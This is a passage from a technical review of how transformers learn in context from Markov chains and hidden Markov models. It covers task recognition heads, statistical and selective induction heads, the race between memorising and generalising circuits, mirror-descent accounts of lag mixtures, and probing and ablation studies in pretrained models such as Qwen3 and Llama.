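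Park and colleagues used two tests to find out which strategy a model uses. They shuffled the prompt, which should change the predictions only if the model uses transitions. They also gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether the model's predictions were closer to the training matrices than to an equally large set of random matrices. If the model only counts, its predictions should be no closer to one set than to the other.

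Models trained on few chains ended up recognising them, while those trained on many chains counted transitions, given enough training. A weighted mix of the four strategies reproduced the models' predictions almost exactly at every stage. Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training.

The number of chains needed for counting depends heavily on the model and the data. When Park and colleagues made the model's vectors four times as wide, transition counting appeared only with 16 times as many chains. With two states instead of ten, it did not appear even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so it is easy to store, and a new one will often resemble one already stored.

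However, matching a model's predictions to a strategy can be misleading. One predictor might treat a coin as certainly fair, while another treats it as equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such cases by having the model generate many long continuations of the same prompt. The first predictor's continuations would each contain about half heads, while each of the second's would contain mostly heads or mostly tails. For Markov chains, they calculated the transition frequencies in each continuation. The switch from recognition to counting as the number of chains grows still appeared in these frequencies, so it is less likely to be an artefact of comparing single predictions.

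### The task recognition head

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind all four strategies in their two-layer transformer. Besides the statistical induction head, which counts transitions, they found a different circuit for recognition from transitions, which they call a task recognition head:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position.
2. The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
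3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt. The average is the task vector.
4. The second MLP decodes the task vector, together with the current state, into probabilities for the next state.

If λ(a, b) is the vector for the pair "a b", the task vector after n states is

φ = (1/n) × [λ(s₀, s₁) + λ(s₁, s₂) + ... + λ(s_{n−1}, s_n)].

The encoding in step 2 has to be nonlinear. If λ(a, b) were one vector for a plus another for b, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. A long run of alternating As and Bs would then look the same as a block of As followed by an equally long block of Bs. Using a separate vector for each pair distinguishes the two sequences, but the model needs an MLP to compute these vectors.

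| | Statistical induction head | Task recognition head |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | attends to the previous state | attends to the previous state |
| Second attention layer | selects states that followed the current one | averages over the whole prompt |
| Source of the transition probabilities | the prompt | the weights |
| Needs MLPs? | no | yes |

Both circuits begin with a head that attends to the previous token, so finding one is not enough to show that a model has an induction head. The circuits differ in the second layer's attention.

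The best evidence for the task vector comes from a swap experiment. Gibson and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from one chain but replaced the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted according to the other chain's transition matrix, much as a function vector can switch a language model's task. The swap also worked when the model recognised chains from their state frequencies.

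During training, the task vector also came to carry more information about the chain's identity, approaching log₂ K bits, the amount needed to pick out one of K chains. Results from linear decoders suggested that the vector represents the probability of each training chain rather than the transition frequencies.

### Counting with a task vector

The same circuit can also generalise to new chains. To test this, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that encodes neighbouring pairs, averages them and decodes the result. It has no attention to match the current state, so it cannot form an induction head. When they trained it on many different chains, its loss on new ones approached that of the best counting strategy, as long as the task vector had at least about 100 entries.

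Ten states form 100 ordered pairs, so a vector with 100 entries can hold the frequency of every pair. In the earlier prompt a b a b b a, "a b" makes up 40% of the pairs, "b a" 40%, "b b" 20% and "a a" none. If the current state is a, the decoder needs only the frequencies of "a a" and "a b", which show that b has always followed a. The decoder has to pick out these two frequencies and compare them, whereas an induction head gets the same result by selecting the right positions.

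With only a few training chains, even a network with a large task vector memorised them and did poorly on new ones. A full transformer whose second attention layer had to average evenly also showed all four strategies when its vectors had about 100 entries. Accurate predictions on new chains therefore do not show that a transformer has an induction head, just as they did not for Mamba.

### A race decides the first threshold

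In Gibson and colleagues' standard transformer, an induction head formed only if training used more than about 94 chains. With fewer, the model went from using state frequencies to recognising chains. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. When training on 94 chains was repeated with 64 random seeds, some runs formed the induction head fairly early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

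The researchers explain this as a race between circuits. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorisation takes longer when there are more of them. The researchers model the output as a weighted average of two circuits' predictions. Training shifts weight towards the circuit that currently predicts better, and the circuit with less weight receives a smaller training signal. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore stay dominant, even if the slower one would eventually have reached a lower loss.

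Two interventions support this explanation. Gibson and colleagues first slowed the learning of the induction circuit by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state, which roughly doubled the threshold. Then they sped up memorisation by supplying the chain's identity to the second MLP, which raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention gives cleaner evidence because it changes only how fast a component learns, not the model's capacity. The second also changes the task, because the model no longer has to work out the chain's identity from the prompt.

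Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already found such a race in a simpler setting. Their one-layer transformer received 100 labelled items, followed by a copy of one of them, and had to give that item's label. One layer was enough because each token contained both an item and its label. The attention head could copy the label from the prompt, or the MLP could memorise the labels of all K items in the training set.

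The model switched from memorising to copying from the prompt at about 10,000 items. Limited capacity cannot explain the switch, since the MLP could eventually memorise even 50,000 items, the largest number tested. The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, while the time to learn copying grew in proportion to N, the number of examples in the prompt. These times are equal when K is proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, so doubling N should raise the number of items at which the model switches about 2.7 times. In the trained transformers, the exponent was 1.41.

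Because the match is this close, a race is a convincing explanation for that model. Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that capacity could matter in other settings, and Gibson and colleagues later found evidence that it does.

### Capacity sets the second threshold

With somewhat more than 94 training chains, the transformer first counted transitions and later switched to recognising chains. Its loss on the training chains fell further, but its predictions on new chains got worse. Recognition eventually replaces counting because knowing the actual transition matrices allows better predictions than estimating them from a prompt of at most 256 states.

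Counting lasted longer when there were more chains. Gibson and colleagues fitted the time until the model switched back with a constant offset plus a term proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. Apart from the offset, going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would make that time about four times as long, and at 7,000 it would become infinite. Extrapolating the decline in the share of chains that the model memorised gave a second estimate of the limit, about 5,000 chains.

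Neither estimate is a direct measurement of the limit, since a model that is still counting might switch to recognising known chains if training continued. Part of the evidence for a real limit comes from the smaller network with a task vector. Adding a layer to its encoder hardly changed the number of chains it could usefully memorise, but removing a layer from its decoder cut that number by a factor of ten. Wider task vectors also raised the limit steeply. The limit therefore seems to come more from the difficulty of storing and retrieving thousands of transition matrices than from the difficulty of telling the chains apart.

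| Number of chains | What the standard transformer does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | learns to recognise chains without forming an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | counts transitions, then gradually memorises the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | keeps counting transitions, if the extrapolation is right |

These numbers come from one architecture and one kind of chain, so they don't indicate how many processes a language model would have to be trained on before it started counting.

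### Why does counting fade?

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported this kind of fading before anyone had studied it in Markov chains. Its 12-layer models could label an image either by copying the label of a similar image in the prompt or by recalling the label from training. The ability to use new labels from the prompt appeared and later disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. More image classes slowed the decline, but adding layers did not.

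The researchers also found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, might prevent the fading, but in Nguyen and Reddy's model the same kind of penalty causes it. Once the attention head has learned to copy labels, little loss remains, so the MLP memorises very slowly. As the MLP gradually takes over, the penalty shrinks the attention weights that are no longer needed. Nguyen and Reddy saw this fading only when the penalty was stronger on the attention head than on the MLP. A uniform penalty also limits memorisation, which may explain why it had the opposite effect in the larger models.

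In-context learning can fade without the induction head disappearing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed the heads in a two-layer attention-only model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a third to classify. By the end of training, the model had learned the label for each class, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt, the model still gave the label from training.

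The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch, and they still attended to a label and copied it. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current token instead, so the second layer no longer received the prompt's pairings of images and labels. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model hardly changed their behaviour, which confirms that the change was in the first layer.

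The two strategies even helped each other. Models trained only on data that required reading labels from the prompt stopped improving for a long time, but they learned quickly when given the second half of a model that had finished switching. Singh and colleagues also changed the data so that models kept copying from the prompt. They included the exact image to be classified in the prompt, rather than just another image of its class, which made the match easier.

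### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the whole course of training with one formula. They treat a model's output as a mix of a memorising predictor, which knows the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which knows only the distribution they came from. The weight on memorising is σ(η), where σ is the sigmoid function and

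η = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β).

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. C_M and C_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated both complexities by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Only α, β and γ are fitted to the trained model.

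Early in training, t is small, so the complexity term favours the simpler, generalising predictor. Later, the loss term grows and memorising takes over. The switch happens when the two terms are equal, so the time it takes is proportional to

[(C_M^β − C_G^β) / ΔL]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in square brackets would make the wait four times as long. The measured time did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The formula also closely predicted the models' outputs for drawing balls from urns, linear regression, and classification. The urn task is the most similar to a Markov chain, but each draw is independent of the one before.

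Wurgaft and colleagues did not test Markov chains, and some of the Markov chain results above are hard to fit into their formula. The formula gives a single answer for each combination of task count and training steps, while Gibson and colleagues saw two very different outcomes near 94 chains. The formula also implies that generalisation lasts indefinitely only if memorising stops being an advantage. For ten-state chains, an ideal memoriser keeps its advantage over counting even with a great many chains, so a permanent end to memorisation at 7,000 would also need a limit on capacity. The two accounts agree on width, since wider MLPs memorised more in the urn task and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

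Two newer theories reproduce the general pattern in simplified models. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) considers documents drawn from a fixed number of topics. With enough topics, the model learns the in-context solution first, and the specialised solution takes longer to replace it as the number of topics grows. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that the loss on new tasks rises during training with few training tasks but falls steadily with many.

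### When the new chains are of a different kind

In most of these tests, the new chains come from the same distribution as the training chains. Lepage and colleagues, whose models made larger errors when transitions were spread more evenly than in training, also varied the number of states. After training on 30 states, the standard models predicted less well on chains with fewer states and could not handle chains with more because they had no vectors for the extra states. Models that gave each state a new random vector in every sequence did only slightly worse than direct estimation from counts, even with more than twice as many states as in training.

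The random vectors initially prevented induction heads from forming. The researchers suspect that copying the previous state into the same vector entries as the current one mixed up the two. They added a block of zeros to every vector to make room for the copy, and used four layers instead of two.

They also found that a model can learn to count from a single transition matrix. A standard model trained on one matrix memorised it. But when they randomly relabelled the states in each sequence, the model did about as well on new chains as one trained on a new matrix every time. With 30 states there are 30!, or about 10³², possible relabellings, which is far too many to memorise. All the relabelled chains share the same set of probabilities, though, so training on them does not prepare a model for chains whose transition probabilities are spread more evenly or less evenly than those in the original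 matrix.

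## What happens when the relevant lag varies or the state is hidden?

In most of the Markov chains discussed so far, the next token depends on tokens at known distances, such as the last one or two in the chains that Edelman and colleagues used, and each token is itself the state. Ordinary text has neither property. The relevant word may be one step back or five, and it may matter because of something not stated in the text, such as its topic.

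### Choosing which earlier token matters

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) dropped the assumption that the distance is known. In their sequences, each token depends only on the token k steps before it, where k is called the lag. With a lag of 2, for example, the odd positions form one Markov chain and the even positions another. Each training sequence gets a random lag from a small set, such as 1, 2 and 3. The transition matrix is the same for every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights and has to infer only the lag.

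A sequence with lag 3 is also an order-3 chain, so a model could in principle count what follows each triple of tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens, that means estimating 625 probabilities from a sequence of 128 tokens. Comparing three possible lags takes far less data.

Suppose that the lag is 1 or 2, and that a token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9. The prompt is A B A B B B A B. From position 3 onwards, both lags assign a probability to each token:

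| Position | Token | Probability if lag is 1 | Probability if lag is 2 | Share for lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The share is the lag-2 probability divided by the sum of the lag-1 and lag-2 probabilities. It averages 0.63, so lag 2 fits better. Under lag 2, the next token depends on the A at position 7 and has a 0.9 probability of being another A. Under lag 1, it would depend on the B at position 8, and the probability of an A would be 0.1.

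D'Angelo and colleagues construct a circuit with three attention layers that does this calculation:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the tokens at the possible lags. The attention scores are the logarithms of the stored transition probabilities, so softmax turns them into the shares in the table.
2. The second layer averages the shares for each lag over the text.
3. The third layer attends to the position at the lag with the highest average and copies the token there. The output matrix converts that token into its row of transition probabilities.

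The paper calls this a selective induction head, though it resembles ordinary induction only loosely. It copies the token that the next token depends on, not the prediction itself, and it never searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token.

An ideal predictor would multiply the probabilities in each column instead of averaging shares. In the example, this makes lag 2 81 times as likely as lag 1. Averaging also picks lag 2. The researchers prove that the true lag has at least as high an expected share as any other when there are only two lags, or when the tokens at the possible lags are independent. For other cases, they rely on numerical checks.

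Trained three-layer transformers matched the construction's accuracy on sets of two to five lags. Two-layer models failed with every arrangement of heads the researchers tried, and models with more than three layers did no better than those with three. The attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the construction's, but those in the second layer differed somewhat. The construction needs one second-layer head per lag to use all the evidence in the text. Trained models with only one such head often beat the single-head version of the construction, and the researchers could not work out how. The evidence for the circuit therefore consists of similar losses and attention patterns, and is weakest for the second layer.

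### Weighting several lags at once

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, let the lag change from token to token. Each sequence has its own hidden weights λ₁, ..., λ_m, which give the probability of using each lag at any step. If π(a, j) is the probability that j follows a, then

P(next token is j) = λ₁ π(token 1 back, j) + ... + λ_m π(token m back, j).

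With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability that another A follows the prompt above would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The matrix π is again the same in every sequence, so the model only has to infer the weights.

The best predictor averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the text, but this average has no simple formula. Mirror descent is an iterative way to improve weights that must stay positive and sum to 1. Each step multiplies every weight by e raised to the gradient of the log-likelihood times a step size η, then rescales the weights. Starting from equal weights, one step makes the weight of lag g proportional to

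exp(η × m × S_g),

where S_g is the sum of that lag's shares, calculated as in the table. In the example, the sums are 2.2 for lag 1 and 3.8 for lag 2. With η = 1/3, lag 2 gets a weight of 0.74. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the exact average is 0.68.

A selective induction head uses the same shares, but its softmax is so sharp that one lag gets all the weight, while here a softer softmax blends the lags. D'Angelo and Flammarion show that a three-layer transformer with one head per layer can compute this single step exactly. They also prove that the result agrees with the ideal average to first order when the evidence is weak and η = 1/(m + 1). In longer texts, one step predicts less well than the ideal average. A few more steps help, but continuing until the weights converge gives the single best-fitting set of weights, which predicts worse than the average.

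Trained three-layer models had about the same error as the one-step formula across a range of sequence lengths. Their attention patterns resembled the construction's, and the first layer had learned a close copy of the transition matrix. This is good evidence that the models compute and add up the shares, but weaker evidence that they perform an optimisation, because a single step from equal weights is just a softmax of totals and could equally be described as a weighted vote. The two descriptions differ only if a deeper model recalculates the shares using its updated weights. A five-layer model performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that the model takes two steps.

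### Inferring how a source is built

Feder and Urbanke tested predictors that aren't told the structure of the source. In one test, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and the other with eight. The two values follow separate Markov chains. The assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so a predictor has to infer it from the sequence. If it succeeds, it needs to estimate only a 2-by-2 and an 8-by-8 transition matrix instead of a 16-by-16 one.

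The following figures are the extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knows everything about the source:

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Best predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Best predictor that looks for the pairs | 0.038 |

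The eight-layer models therefore use the pairs. A circuit that only counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current token could not do this, and the two-layer models perform no better than such a circuit.

In another test, the training data mixed three families of sources without labels. The ideal predictor weights the three families' predictions by how well each family fits the text so far. After four tokens, four-layer transformers came within about 0.005 bits of this ideal.

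The models also reproduced the ideal predictor's mistakes. Feder and Urbanke trained two-layer models on sources with a fixed assignment of 64 tokens to pairs, then scrambled the assignment in the test. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of the ideal predictor for the training data was still 2.30 bits per token higher than necessary, and the transformer's was 2.31 bits higher. Sharing a large, specific error is more informative than sharing a low loss, because many methods could achieve a low loss. However, Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that the models compute the ideal average, and they did not trace a circuit.

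### When the state is hidden

In a hidden Markov model, the states follow a Markov chain, but the predictor sees only the token each state emits. Suppose there are three hidden states, where Z emits 0 and both F and S emit 1. After Z or S, the next state is Z or F with equal probability. After F, the next state is always S, so 1s come in pairs.

| Text since the last 0 | Hidden state | Probability that the next token is 1 |
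|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | F | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | S | 0.5 |
| 0 1 1 1 | F | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | S | 0.5 |

A predictor that uses the last three tokens gets the same input, 1 1 1, in both of the bottom rows, so at best it can average the two cases and predict 1 with probability 0.75. A longer window fails in the same way on longer runs of 1s, so no fixed number of tokens is enough. This limits n-gram heads of any order, but a predictor can avoid the problem by tracking whether the length of the run is odd or even.

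In this example, the text since the last 0 determines the state. When states emit tokens more randomly, the predictor has only a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state. To update it after a new token, the predictor passes the old belief through the transition matrix, multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting that token, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the best possible prediction if the transition and emission probabilities are known. A model learning in context must also estimate those probabilities. The small transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on hidden automata seemed to avoid the problem by matching recent symbols regardless of the state.

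### How well do pretrained models predict such sequences?

Ordinary language models are not trained for this kind of task, and they have only limited success at it even when the states are visible. Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters sequences of digits from ten-state Markov chains. The models' predictions were better than those based on counts of each state, but worse than those based on counts of transitions between states. The researchers did not study how the models made their predictions.

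Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested Qwen and Llama models, without further training, on 234 hidden Markov models with 2 to 64 states and tokens. They generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens from each hidden Markov model. They compared the results with those of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states and was given the true probabilities.

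Accuracy usually rose with prompt length and approached Viterbi's when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden chain mixed fast, meaning that earlier states soon had little influence on later ones. The researchers measured mixing by the factor by which this influence shrinks at each step. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the influence remains if the factor is 0.5, and about 90% if it is 0.99. The models needed longer prompts when mixing was slow, and they sometimes failed to reach Viterbi's accuracy when the sequences were also highly random. Viterbi also did worse in those cases. With randomness held constant, the number of states did not affect how fast the models improved.

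Dai and colleagues also compared the models with methods that learn from the sequence. In a representative case with eight states and eight tokens, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters did better than all of them:

- **Baum–Welch** estimates the hidden Markov model's probabilities. Although it was told the number of states, it improved slowly and unreliably.
- **Spectral learning** predicts from the statistics of short runs of tokens without estimating those probabilities directly. It approached the best result, but only with long prompts.
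- **N-gram counting** worked best with bigrams, because longer contexts occurred too rarely. Bigrams still could not capture everything, since the states were hidden.
- **Small neural networks** trained from scratch were unstable. The researchers averaged these results over only 16 sequences because of the cost.

The results are less conclusive about hidden states than they look. When mixing was fast, a predictor that knew the true probabilities but saw only the last token was almost as accurate as Viterbi. An ordinary induction head could therefore account for much of the language models' performance in the cases where they did best. Viterbi is also an imperfect standard, because it relies on the single most likely sequence of hidden states, while the best prediction averages over all possible hidden states.

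The researchers also tested language models on data from animals. In one experiment, mice turned a wheel left or right in response to an image. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, the language model predicted their choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. In the other experiment, rats had to learn which side was more likely to give a reward as the probabilities drifted. Longer prompts barely helped with this task, and the language model did much worse than a specialised program. These results all concern accuracy, as the study did not examine the models' internals.

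### What algorithm do they use?

The same group (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the models in a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They first compared 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against several algorithms on 75 four-state hidden Markov models. This time the standard was the best possible prediction, calculated from beliefs about the hidden state. They ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well on short prompts, where the language models did not. Spectral learning and two kinds of n-gram predictor remained, but none matched the language models in every case.

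The n-gram predictors fit a small regression model to the text so far, using the last n tokens as inputs, rather than just counting. In the linear version, each of the n tokens contributes separately to the prediction, so the model can learn from contexts that never recur in full. The nonlinear version has a separate weight for each combination of the n tokens. The researchers call both versions "soft n-grams".

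They then examined Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. For each layer, they reduced the activations to the few directions that varied most and trained a linear probe to recover each algorithm's internal quantities. To test whether the model uses these quantities, they ran it on one sequence, replaced part of the activation at the last position with information from another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

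These tests gave different results in two cases. In the first, mixing was slow and the tokens were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine evidence over a long stretch of text. In the second, mixing was fast and each token nearly identified its state.

| | Slow mixing, noisy tokens | Fast mixing, clear tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover bigram predictions? | yes | yes |
| Does changing them change the output? | hardly | yes |
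| Does changing soft n-gram predictions change the output? | yes | yes |

The model therefore contains bigram information even when it relies on richer information. In the first case, its predictions were close to those of a linear n-gram by the 64th token but still differed from bigram and spectral predictions after 4,096 tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the answer from a limited window of recent tokens, even where using more of the text would lower the loss. This qualifies the earlier finding of near-optimal accuracy, because in many hidden Markov models a limited window can predict almost as well as full inference.

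The comparison with bigrams is more convincing than the one with spectral learning. The soft n-gram quantity that the researchers changed is a prediction of the next token, so it is close to the model's output. The spectral quantity is an internal state that must first be converted into a prediction, so changing the output through it may be harder.

The probes could also recover the ideal belief about the hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) had already reported such beliefs in transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, a belief is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. As tokens arrive, these points can form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues found in the residual stream. Dai and colleagues found a noisier version in Qwen3,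 which had not been trained on that source.

The pattern alone does not show that a model predicts by updating beliefs. In the slow-mixing case, a probe could recover the belief from Qwen3's first three layers, but replacing activations steered the prediction only in later layers. A probe also recovered the belief well in OLMo 2 1B, which did poorly on the task, but replacing even the whole activation did not steer the output.

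The analysis works on whole layers, so it does not identify which heads produce soft n-gram predictions. These predictions might come from n-gram heads that give weight to partial matches, since those heads also combine evidence from several recent tokens, but the study does not test this.

### Do induction heads produce these predictions?

Answering this requires ablating induction heads in a pretrained model while it predicts random sequences. The closest tests use the random walks on a graph mentioned earlier. *ICLR* (2025) placed familiar words at random on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of steps between neighbouring words. These sequences form a Markov chain.

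Because the model's internal vectors come to mirror the grid, it might use the layout to choose the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, that the model repeats whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. This always produces a valid step, because consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours. Of the model's 1,024 heads, the researchers ablated those that behaved most strongly as induction heads or previous-token heads, and accuracy fell substantially.

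This is direct causal evidence in a pretrained model, but the task is easy for an induction head. Any neighbour counts as correct, so the model never has to estimate how often each one follows. A head that copied a single earlier successor would do as well as a statistical induction head.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by mixing walks on two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the model's activations represented both graphs at once, in separate directions. They conclude that neither copying local transitions nor tracking the overall structure is a sufficient explanation.

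*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models reliably continued a walk on a graph when it appeared as the start of their own reply, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message. A model's internal vectors can therefore reflect a graph that the model cannot use later.

The sequences of shuffled chunks that Saanum and colleagues used come closer to having a hidden state, because the next token depends on the type of the current chunk, which the prompt never labels. They showed that the models depend on induction heads here, and also looked for heads that carry information about chunk types. A linear probe on the outputs of some heads could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. Removing the heads with the highest scores sharply reduced the models' accuracy, and the remaining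 induction heads attended less to successors from the right type of chunk. Removing the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect.

These experiments are strong evidence that pretrained models use induction heads to predict sequences with a hidden context. But the order of tokens within each chunk is fixed, so once a model has identified the chunk, it can usually copy the answer. A short window of recent tokens is also enough to identify the chunk, but not the hidden state in the example with paired 1s. Bajaj and colleagues' list-recall experiments require even less estimation, because each repeated word has only one earlier successor.

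The missing experiment is to remove a pretrained model's induction heads and test it on Markov chains with unequal transition probabilities. If those heads count transitions, the predictions should move away from the transition frequencies and towards the overall token frequencies, and removing other heads should have much less effect. The same ablation on hidden Markov models could show whether soft n-gram predictions depend on induction heads or on another part of the model.
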